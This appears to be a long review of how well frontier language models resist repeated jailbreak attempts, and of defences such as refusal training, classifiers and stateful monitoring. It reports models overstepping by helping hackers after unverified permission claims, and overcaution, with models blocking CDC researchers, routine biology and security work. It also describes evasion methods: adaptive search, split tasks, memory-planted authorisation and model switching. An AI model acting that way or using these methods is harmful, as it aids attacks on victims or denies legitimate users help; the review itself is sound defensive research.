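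As with any refusal, usually blocking one part of a split task only delays an attacker who can retry, and the attacker can shorten the delay by learning from which requests are blocked. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, an attacker with one fixed approach typically completed 47% of tasks, while one that learned from which requests the service allowed or blocked completed 99%. The service learns much less from the same decisions, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an ordinary user.

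## How well current models hold in tests and in recorded misuse

Most of the attacks described so far targeted small or outdated models. Researchers have also tested leading models released in 2026, and logs of how such models responded to real hackers have become available. The results vary widely. A large automated search found no reusable jailbreak for two of the models, while a third gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests after the attacker added one short piece of text.

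### Four attacks on three Anthropic models

One of the most detailed recent tests is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It covers Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later round added Fable 5.1. The 7,826 harmful requests fall into ten categories, such as cybersecurity, fraud and other crime, and child safety. An open model with its refusals removed acted as the attacker and used four kinds of attack:

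- Tree search (TAP) develops whichever versions of a request score best.
- Iterative refinement (PAIR) keeps revising a request until it works.
- Persuasion rewords the request once, using arguments that might sway a person, and gets no feedback.
- Fixed disguises apply one of six set changes to the text, also without feedback.

During each attack, an automatic scorer flagged replies that looked harmful. Five language models, each from a different company, then judged every flagged reply, and Franco counted a success only if at least four rated it harmful.

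| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Tree search and persuasion combined | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Only tree search and persuasion ran in full against all three models, so the last row is the fairest overall comparison, and the newest model did worst there.

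Franco counts a whole search as one attempt. A tree search could send the target up to 36 requests, and iterative refinement could send up to 96 (eight parallel streams of 12 rounds each). The 8.5% for tree search is therefore closer to an ASR@36 than an ASR@1. An attempt with a fixed disguise is a single request, so part of the gap between 0.17% and 8.5% exists because tree search can send more requests per attempt, but this can't explain most of it. Each harmful request was sent in all six disguises, and even if every success was on a different harmful request, the disguises together would have succeeded on only 1.0% of harmful requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.2% with Fable 5.

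The panel was stricter than its four-of-five rule suggests. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four rated between 58% and 67% harmful, so most confirmed successes needed all four of the others to agree. The panel was also not shown successes that the scorer had missed, so the rates are more likely to be too low than too high. However, no one has checked a large sample of the panel's verdicts by hand, and the tests did not include the output filters and monitoring used in real products, which would stop some attacks.

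### How soon the searches succeeded

The first step of the tree search produced 247 of 477 recorded successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. These totals differ from the confirmed counts used for the table. Franco concludes that further steps gain an attacker little.

That conclusion holds only for short searches, because the tree search stopped after three steps. It doesn't show whether an attacker who continued for 30 steps would have succeeded with many more requests. The early successes also make it unclear how much the attacker gained from adapting. In a standard tree search, the attacker writes the first batch of requests before seeing any reply. If Franco's software worked this way, about half of this "adaptive" attack's successes came from sending several well-written versions at once, without any feedback from the target.

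A tree search succeeded 12 times as often as a single persuasive request against Fable 5, but only slightly more often against Fable 5.1. An attacker targeting Fable 5.1 could therefore succeed almost as often with a single request.

### Why the newest model did worst

Fable 5.1's poor result is mostly due to persuasion, which worked 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5. But Franco also changed the attacker between the two rounds, from one of Alibaba's Qwen models to a newer one. The newer attacker may have written better requests, so the difference can't be attributed to the target models alone.

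Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain everything, because it should have raised success rates for every attack, whereas the gap between the two Fable models was much smaller for tree search. On child safety, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Persuasion gets only one try, with no search to make up for a badly written request, so a better writer should help it most. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would resolve this, but Franco has not done so.

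The ranking also depends partly on the judging rule. If only one or two judges had to agree, Opus 4.8 would rank as the weakest model instead of Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the strongest under every rule.

The averages don't show how much results differ between subjects. Under attacks combining tree search and persuasion, Fable 5.1 complied with 45.6% of attempts to get help with psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 complied with 26.7% of attempts on phishing and ransomware, where the rates for both Fable models were at or close to zero. Fable 5 had the highest rate of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. An attacker usually wants one kind of help, so the overall average may be a poor guide to that attacker's chances.

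### When the model returns nothing

The three models also differed in how often they replied at all. Across tree search and persuasion, 9% of attempts against Opus 4.8 drew an empty response, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 44% for Fable 5. If we count only the attempts that drew some text, the success rates are:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
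| Persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The differences in tree search nearly disappear, but those in persuasion remain. Franco infers that Fable 5 appears strong against tree search largely because it declines to engage.

This helps to explain the result, but it doesn't make Fable 5 any less protective, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty response. The second table also doesn't compare the models like for like, since Fable 5 answered fewer attempts, and these may have differed in difficulty from the ones Opus 4.8 answered. For a retry pipeline, it matters most whether an empty response would come back every time or only sometimes.

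A model that often returns nothing may also frustrate ordinary users. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis can measure this because it includes harmless requests about the same kinds of harm, while Franco's test used only harmful requests.

The index is much narrower than Franco's list. It concentrates on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out subjects such as manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment. The index would therefore not count Fable 5.1's worst subject against the model. Franco's reading of some confirmed successes shows why such cases are difficult. About a fifth of the replies began by refusing, objecting or taking an educational tone. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the attacker gets the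 list, but someone trying to recognise an abusive partner would need much the same list.

### From one attempt to a hundred

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that one attempt will get past a model's safeguards. Its tests use jailbreak attacks, some of them over several turns, so the figures aren't rates for plain requests. For help with chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both of which date from November 2026. For biological weapons, Gemini 4 Neon's figure is 6.2%.

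A rate for a single attempt is compatible with very different results over many attempts. Suppose that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that attempts are independent. If 1.4% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, ASR@100 is still 1.4%. If every request has the same 1.4% chance, ASR@100 is 76%. Every other mixture falls somewhere in between:

| Single-attempt rate | Possible range at 10 attempts | Possible range at 100 attempts |
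|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1.4% to 13% | 1.4% to 76% |
| 5.7% | 5.7% to 44% | 5.7% to 99.7% |

The ranges overlap so much that the model with the lower rate at one attempt could have the higher rate at a hundred. A tester would have to publish results for both one and a hundred attempts to show whether this happens. An attacker who adapts could achieve a rate above either range.

### Attacks that work on nearly every request

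Retrying is unnecessary if one method works almost every time. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describe such a method in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the researchers added the same short piece of text to every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of them.

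If every request had that 0.3% chance of success, it would typically take hundreds of repeated attempts to get an answer, but with the added text one attempt is usually enough. This model would score as extremely safe on a benchmark made up only of direct requests.

This result differs from Franco's finding that fixed disguises hardly ever work, but Franco tested six well-known disguises on models whose developer has had time to train against them. A different text or model can give the opposite result. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, adds that a reusable text lets people with little skill extract harmful content at scale. A developer can respond to a known attack on a hosted model by changing the service, but can't fix downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

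With a reusable attack, the persistence goes into finding the method. FAR.AI has estimated the cost of doing this. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it defines a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Its software recombined the building blocks of known jailbreaks and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak in July 2026 was:

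| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably over $14,000 |

An attacker pays to find a jailbreak only once. If the $58 jailbreak for Grok 4.5 were then used for 1,000 harmful requests, the search would have cost about six cents per request. Counting attempts per request would miss most of the attacker's effort and make the model look even weaker than it is, or stronger than it is if the tester never searched for a jailbreak.

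This test and Franco's both included Fable 5, and their results are compatible, though they look different. Tree search got past Fable 5 on 5.0% of Franco's requests, far short of the three quarters required for a universal jailbreak. Fable 5's failures were also concentrated in subjects such as misinformation, which FAR.AI did not test. In cybersecurity, which both tests covered, tree search and persuasion together succeeded in only 0.3% of Franco's attempts.

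The $14,000 figure applies to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's software. According to FAR.AI, an expert who learned from partial successes could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI also held back some kinds of attack, so the two models for which it found nothing may still be vulnerable to them.

Multi-turn conversations can also get around these defences. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by steering the conversation gradually, with success rates of up to 88%. This rate is hard to compare with FAR.AI's because the information they obtained about biological weapons could be anything from well-known history to laboratory methods. Safeguards can also be too strict. The same article reports that Claude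 blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

### How much persistence real hackers needed

Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected evidence of real misuse in prompt logs from hackers' computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026). *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini et al., 2026) analyses the logs and reports no sophisticated disguises. Most of the time, the hacker claimed to have permission and the model complied.

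One operator was building a system to email tens of millions of old addresses, and asked the model about the law. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator disputed the legal point, the model partly conceded it but kept its main objection. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of their own website. The model accepted this without evidence and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". The names of the datasets suggested that the addresses came from other companies, but the model invented an innocent explanation for them.

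This was a manual adaptive attack, and it took two replies. The model had explained its objection, so the operator knew what claim would remove it. A retry pipeline could adapt in the same way, but the operator didn't need one.

Other hackers avoided arguing with the model. A fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a claim of authorization in the assistant's persistent memory, so the software supplied that claim to the model at the start of every later session. Axios reports that some hackers opened fresh sessions partway through a task to get past restrictions.

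Some refusals held. One hacker's assistant declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization and refused to make a form for stealing login details. In other sessions, the same hacker said things like "it's my own site" and got help with password attacks. The assistant often demanded proof of permission from another user, who appeared to be a novice looking for bug bounties, which are payments for reporting flaws. That user could sometimes continue by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty.

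A refusal can also come too late. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* (2026) describes an inexperienced hacker who used a model to build tools for overwhelming websites with traffic and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model objected only after it had supplied the basic tools. The hacker then spent considerable effort trying to get more help from it. A test that covered only the final exchanges would record the model as resisting misuse.

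Much of the repetition in the logs involved attacks on the victims' systems rather than attempts to get past the model's refusals. One assistant tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website without success. Another took more than 4,200 actions across two long sessions, including repeated attempts at an exploit that never gave the hacker control. Once a model has agreed to help, an agent can keep retrying the harmful task for as long as the user likes.

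The logs can't be used to estimate how often models refuse hackers in general, because they come from people careless enough to expose them, and Biasini and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a user was a criminal or an authorized tester. They do show that some successful misuse required very little persistence. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a similar case from June 2026, in which the hacker breached 14 companies.

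### Why a claim of permission works in hacking

These hackers seem to have had a much easier time than FAR.AI's software did with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences between models may explain part of this, but the requests also differ. Testing a website for weaknesses is legal with the owner's permission and often a crime without it, though the commands may be identical. A model usually can't check who owns the site. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they also have to support people who do this work for a living.

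Claiming to have permission should help less when someone asks for a working biological weapon, because hardly any claim would make that request acceptable. We therefore shouldn't infer from the hackers' experience that refusals of such requests are equally weak, or from a high score on those requests that a model will refuse to help a hacker.

Splitting an attack among several agents may also help it avoid refusals. Biasini and colleagues describe Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that divided its campaigns among more than a dozen specialized agents and 15 sets of instructions, each covering one stage. No agent had the whole objective. The toolkit broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found little or no evidence that a model had objected. This is consistent with laboratory tests, in which agents refused far fewer tasks when they received them one piece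 at a time.

The approach is older than the current models. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the attackers in an espionage campaign had used Claude Code and split up their work. In both cases, planning replaced repeated attempts. The attackers arranged the work so that the model had little reason to refuse, so they had few refusals to overcome.

### When a refusal sends the attacker to another model

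One of the hackers in the Talos logs wanted to attack small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The first model refused, and the hacker spent a lot of time trying to change its answer before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work without objection. The hacker's agent later copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users.

The attack succeeded even though the first model refused every time. When an attacker can choose among several models, the chance of success is the chance that at least one of them will help. A developer can make its own model less likely to help, but the attacker can still use whichever sufficiently capable model is least likely to refuse.

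In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that refusals now hurt defenders more than attackers, who mostly don't need jailbreaks because they can pick a model that won't refuse them. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate. The model refused, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Bianco believes the restrictions on leading models were once worth accepting because those models reasoned better, but that open-weight models have since closed most of that gap.

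Kimi K3, a predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was still well behind the most capable US models in hacking ability when British and American government institutes tested it. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. But in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same set of tests. A refusal by a leading model could therefore still deny a hacker valuable help if the only alternative was Kimi K3. It would matter much less for simpler work, such as the attacks on Telegram applications, where the uncensored model was already good enough.

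## Making each attempt less likely to succeed

A developer can make a retry pipeline less effective by lowering p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Two ways to do this are to train the model to refuse more reliably and to add filters that read the request, the reply or both and block whatever looks harmful. If p is small and attempts are independent, dividing p by ten means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success.

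### Several routes to refusal

As a language model reads a request, it turns the text into lists of numbers called activations. In many models, refusal depends heavily on one pattern in these numbers, which researchers call a refusal direction. They can estimate it by averaging the activations for harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed this direction from four small open models while the models were running, and the models then complied with 60% to 92% of harmful requests. Six very different jailbreaks also weakened this direction, by up to 83%.

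Coalson and Hong call such models fail-open, because they comply when one part of the refusal mechanism stops working. A fail-closed model would still refuse, like a door that stays locked when the power goes out. To build one, they repeat three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove it from the activations, along with every direction found in earlier rounds.
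3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

In step 2, the software replaces each activation h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. This removes the part of h along those directions, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that did best in a small separate test.

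In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the trained model raised the attacker's success rate only from 0% to 1%. In another copy, trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. Training against one direction at a time therefore doesn't produce independent routes. It is less clear what the version that resisted the attack learned, since only the first five of its directions were active on harmful requests.

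Coalson and Hong also ran best-of-N jailbreaking, which retries a request with random changes to its text, against two models. The table compares their method with four earlier training methods. It also shows what share of 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones each model answered.

| Added training | Llama 2 7B: attack success at 7,200 attempts | Llama 2 7B: harmless requests answered | Gemma 2 2B: attack success at 7,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B: harmless requests answered |
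|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 72% | 82% | 98% |
| Fail-closed | 14% | 46% | 12% | 88% |
| DeepRefusal | 24% | 60% | 8% | 34% |
| LAT | 20% | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| CAT | 22% | 20% | 48% | 64% |
| Augmented refusal training | 58% | 30% | 12% | 40% |

On Gemma, two of the earlier methods did better than fail-closed training and one did equally well. DeepRefusal had the lowest success rate, but the model refused about two thirds of the harmless requests. Its lead also shrank, from 1.3% against 7.5% at 1,200 attempts to 8% against 12% at 7,200. The success rates at 7,200 attempts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests that the test used 50 requests, so the final gap may be only two requests. The comparison on harmless requests may favour fail-closed training, because that training included 200 other requests from the same collection.

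The best-of-N test covered only these two small models, from 2023 and 2024. Fail-closed training also cut the average success rate of six jailbreaks from 46.0% to 1.9% on Granite 4.1 8B, a 2026 model from IBM. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which may represent refusal differently. After the training, attackers who can write the first words of Llama 3 8B's reply still succeeded at least 83.5% of the time.

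### Checking an answer while writing it

Some jailbreaks hide a harmful request inside a puzzle or a multi-step task, so that the model works out the request only while answering. *REFLECTOR* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful content in these replies appears only after the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words). By then, a model that has learned to refuse in its opening words has already started to help. The paper's method trains a model to stop partway through a reply and check what it has written.

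In the first stage of training, software cuts off a reply at a random point. A stronger model adds a short passage that identifies the harm and proposes a safer course, and the original model continues from there to a safe ending. The researchers then train the model on these corrected replies. In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and receives a reward:

reward = 1 if the final reply is harmless, 0 if it is harmful, plus λ if the model checked itself and the reply is harmless, or minus λ if it checked itself and the reply is harmful

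The trained model withstood more than 90% of these indirect attacks, and it did better on a set of school maths problems. But withstanding 90% of attacks isn't enough when an attacker can retry. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts.

The check can also come too late. In one of the paper's examples, the model writes the first step of a cyberattack before correcting itself. A retry pipeline could save the text before each correction, unless the service withholds it until the check is complete. The reward doesn't penalise refusing harmless requests, so a developer would need to test for over-refusal separately.

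### Filters that read both sides of a conversation

A filter can stop a harmful reply even after the model has agreed to help. The best-documented example is the system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules for what to allow, such as help with college chemistry homework, and what to block, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic generates example conversations from these rules and trains the filters on them. In the original design, one filter checked the request and another checked the reply.

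These filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

Testers later found two weaknesses. They could scatter fragments of a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model reply in code words. A reply about "food flavorings" looks innocent without the request that defines the term. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced a filter that checks the reply together with the request. To reduce computation, a probe first screens each conversation using the model's own activations, which takes almost no extra computation, and sends about 5.5% of conversations to the filter. For those conversations, the system blocks or allows the reply based on a weighted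 average of the probe's and filter's scores.

The researchers paid people to look for a single method that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a method as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk methods found | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
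|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system is clearly much cheaper to run. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker, because it depends on a single discovery. If the first and final systems were equally strong and discoveries came at random, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about 15% of the time. Testing conditions, including the questions and payments, also changed between systems.

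Most of the 198,000 attempts went into searching for a reusable method, so one discovery among them doesn't mean that an attempt has a 1 in 198,000 chance of success. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) believes its Boundary Point Jailbreaking was the first automated attack to defeat Constitutional Classifiers. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours trying to break the classifiers and found only one fully successful attack.

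### Why the layers' failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a model would comply with 5% of an attacker's attempts, and a filter reading the requests would miss 2% of them. If these failures are independent, both layers fail on 5% × 2% = 0.1% of attempts. That is much better than either layer alone, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

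The failures probably aren't independent, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from the filter. If the model fails with probability p, the filter fails with probability m, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then:

chance that both fail = pm + ρ × √[p(1 − p) × m(1 − m)]

A correlation of 0.1 between the filter's failures and the model's raises the chance that both fail on a given attempt from 0.1% to 0.4%. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts then rises from 63% to 98%. In the worst case, the model complies with every request that the filter misses. Both layers then fail on 2% of attempts, and the attacker has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

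In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) built two filters for diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a reply at once instead of writing from left to right. One filter reads the model's activations for the request, and the other reads its activations for the reply while the reply is still blank. Without a filter, one of the models complied every time with an attack that wraps harmful requests in harmless-looking scenarios. The first filter missed 23.3% of these requests and the second missed 39.4%. Both filters missed 18.9%, about twice the 9.2% expected if their failures had been independent.

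A developer can gain more from adding a filter that makes different mistakes than from adding a similar one. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a filter's scores than two filters' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, even though all three were trained on similar data.

Getting past several layers can also make the attacker's results worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks designed to evade the older filters. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other. They don't regard this as reliable protection, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

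### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, but the results can be misleading. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences with attacks chosen to suit each one (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Some of their software trained a language model to write better attacks, and some kept the most promising attempts and modified them further. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

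The defenses that failed included both model training and filters. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to produce nonsense when its activations turn harmful, failed on every request. Of four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, three let through more than 90% of attacks and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

Most of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model is processing. The two aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better: attacks had a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO, which adds protective text to each request. However, these percentages aren't chances of success per attempt. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets to test whether each defence could be broken at all. They also gave the attacking software the filters' confidence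 scores, which a real service could keep secret.

*Beyond the Prompt* shows how much such scores can help an attacker. Its detector, which combines the two filters' scores, let through an average of 3.31% of requests across nine fixed attacks on the main test model. Hazimeh and colleagues then gave the combined score to PAIR, the attack that keeps revising a request, and within nine rounds it succeeded at least once on 11.11% of the requests. The fixed version of PAIR had succeeded on only 0.56%. Some of this roughly twentyfold increase must come from having more attempts. An attacker with full access to the filters could probably do better, but the researchers did not test one.

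The results for fail-closed training need the same caution. Coalson and Hong optimized three of their six attacks directly against each trained model, which is a stronger test than reusing old attack text. But these were general-purpose attacks, and best-of-N doesn't adapt at all. An attack designed to weaken several refusal directions at once might succeed on many more than 12% or 14% of requests.

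### What developers expect from these defences

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks. It aims to make successful jailbreaks hard to find and to limit their harm with further layers of defense, including monitoring after the fact. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend filters as a useful but limited way to stop unsophisticated attackers.

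Anthropic also sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter's boundary should then get help only with requests in that margin, not the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic had to defend this reasoning in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. When the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic argued that the method had reached only the safety margin, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. Retries could still exploit the remaining cases, but Anthropic says the output that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which, if true, matters more than the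 percentage blocked.

The company made a related argument to SecurityWeek when Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, published screenshots from Fable 5. A spokesperson said that coaxing the model to continue after a refusal was a familiar limitation, and that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. On this view, the model's own refusal is one of the weaker layers of protection.

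In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI roughly measures safeguards by how long his team needs to break a model. He reports that some have improved a lot, though all remain vulnerable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's low-cost search had found no universal jailbreak for that model, so a high estimated cost for one kind of attacker doesn't rule out success by another.

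### The cost in refused harmless requests

A filter scores each conversation and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Adding a second filter has a similar effect if the system blocks any request that either filter flags. On the main test model in *Beyond the Prompt*, this rule raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to 20%, from 12.2% with the first filter alone. Averaging the two scores, as the final detector does, lowered the rate to 15.6%.

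These filters can have little effect on most users. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic during a month when it ran without blocking anything, while the original filters refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. But most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so the average is a poor guide to how the filters affect chemists and biologists.

Fable 5's biology filter shows how many harmless questions a strict safeguard can block. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Even "What is protein?" was sent to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced these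 switches by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

Switching to a weaker model inconveniences ordinary users less than a flat refusal, because they still get an answer. It can also help an attacker slightly, because Anthropic tells users when a filter has blocked a request. A retry pipeline can use that notice to detect a blocked attempt instead of inferring it from the reply.

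In cybersecurity, the burden falls mainly on people who defend computer systems. The filter that stopped Amazon's method also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic intends Fable 5's filters to block work on bug bounties and penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. It acknowledges that these jobs are routine, but plans to keep blocking them until it can better limit access to people it can trust.

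## Judging attempts together instead of one at a time

The filters described so far check one request or one conversation at a time, so an attacker's thousandth attempt gets the same check as the first. The company that serves the model can examine attempts together, because they all pass through its computers. Ten thousand slightly different versions of one harmful request would stand out in its records. The pieces of a split task, or a group of new accounts taking turns at the same problem, might also stand out. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by combining evidence from separate Claude Code sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*.

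A stateful defence's record of earlier requests can cover one session, one account or everyone who uses the service.

### Memory within a session

In *THRD* (2026), a model rates each reply after the user has received it, and the system uses that rating when deciding on the next message. A partly helpful reply rarely breaks a rule by itself, but it can show that the conversation is moving towards harm.

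Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoopGuard*, carry this record across separate attempts, each a complete request in its own right. One agent rates how suspicious each attempt is and combines the ratings:

score after *t* attempts = σ(Σ λ^(t−k) × *f*ₖ)

Here *f*ₖ is the rating of attempt *k*, λ makes older attempts count for less, and σ keeps the total within a fixed range. As the score rises, the replies become vaguer. A second agent writes decoys, which look like progress but contain nothing harmful, and keeps them consistent with earlier decoys. A third searches the log for attack patterns, and a fourth combines the others' output and chooses the reply.

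On GPT-5, 1.1% of the multi-round attacks succeeded, compared with 3.0% against the best of five earlier defences. The advantage was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.6% versus 2.8%) and DeepSeek-V3 (6.0% versus 6.8%). The paper's headline figure is a 78.9% reduction in attack success. A longer version, *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), reports a 69% reduction averaged over the earlier defences, but the gain over the best of them is mostly far smaller.

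The decoys may matter more to a retry pipeline than the lower success rate, because the pipeline stops with a worthless result if the attacker's judge accepts one. On GPT-5, the researchers' own judge rated about 30% of outcomes in the multi-round attacks as successful misdirection. However, testing whether the answer performs the task would expose many decoys. If the system mistook an honest user for an attacker, that user would also get a misleading answer, which is worse than a refusal. Even in ordinary conversations, CoopGuard lowered GPT-5's completeness score from 8.4 to 7.6.

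*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, in which a small model keeps a short note of anything relevant to security as an agent works. The model updates the note before each action, then uses it to decide whether to approve or block that action. In one example, an agent finds a confidential document, looks up an outside contact and prepares to email the document to that person. The model approves the first two steps and blocks the third.

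Training rewards the judge for each correct verdict and scores each note by the verdicts that follow, so the model learns to keep clues that matter only later. Wang and colleagues tested several versions against chains of harmless-looking actions. They then had the attacker target the memory and the judge directly.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded when aimed at the defence |
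|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| Trained judge, no memory | 16.7% | 77.8% | 25.0% |
| Memory and judge, untrained | 0% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Memory and judge, trained | 8.3% | 94.4% | 12.5% |

The untrained version stopped every ordinary attack only because it blocked everything. When attackers added false claims of approval, the model wrote the claims into its note as facts and began to let harmful actions through. The success rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests the test used 24 attacks, so the trained version's 8.3% and 12.5% would be two and three successes.

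A stronger attacker, a coding agent that could read both the note and the judge's reasons, succeeded 25% of the time against the trained version. It gave innocent explanations that nothing in the record could contradict. Real hackers similarly claimed to own the websites they were attacking, and a longer memory doesn't help a model check such a claim. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, memory helped the target mainly in one of three scenarios.

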